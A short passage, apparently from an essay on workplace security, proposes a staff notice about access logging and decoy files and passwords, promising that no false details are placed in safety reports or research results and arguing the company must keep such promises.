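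It may be more useful to tell staff where there are no decoys. A company could promise not to put false details in safety reports or fake rows in the tables researchers use for their results. A thief would learn that these places are safe to search, but decoys there would do too much harm to be worth using.

A notice along these lines might read:

> We log access to files, passwords and systems, and use decoys to detect theft. Please don't search for the decoys or test them. We won't discipline you for opening a file you have permission to open. If you find a password, report it and don't try it. We never put false information in safety reports or research results.

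The company has to keep each of these promises. If it disciplined a researcher for opening a decoy on a drive they had permission to read, colleagues would have good reason to doubt the promise about safety reports too.
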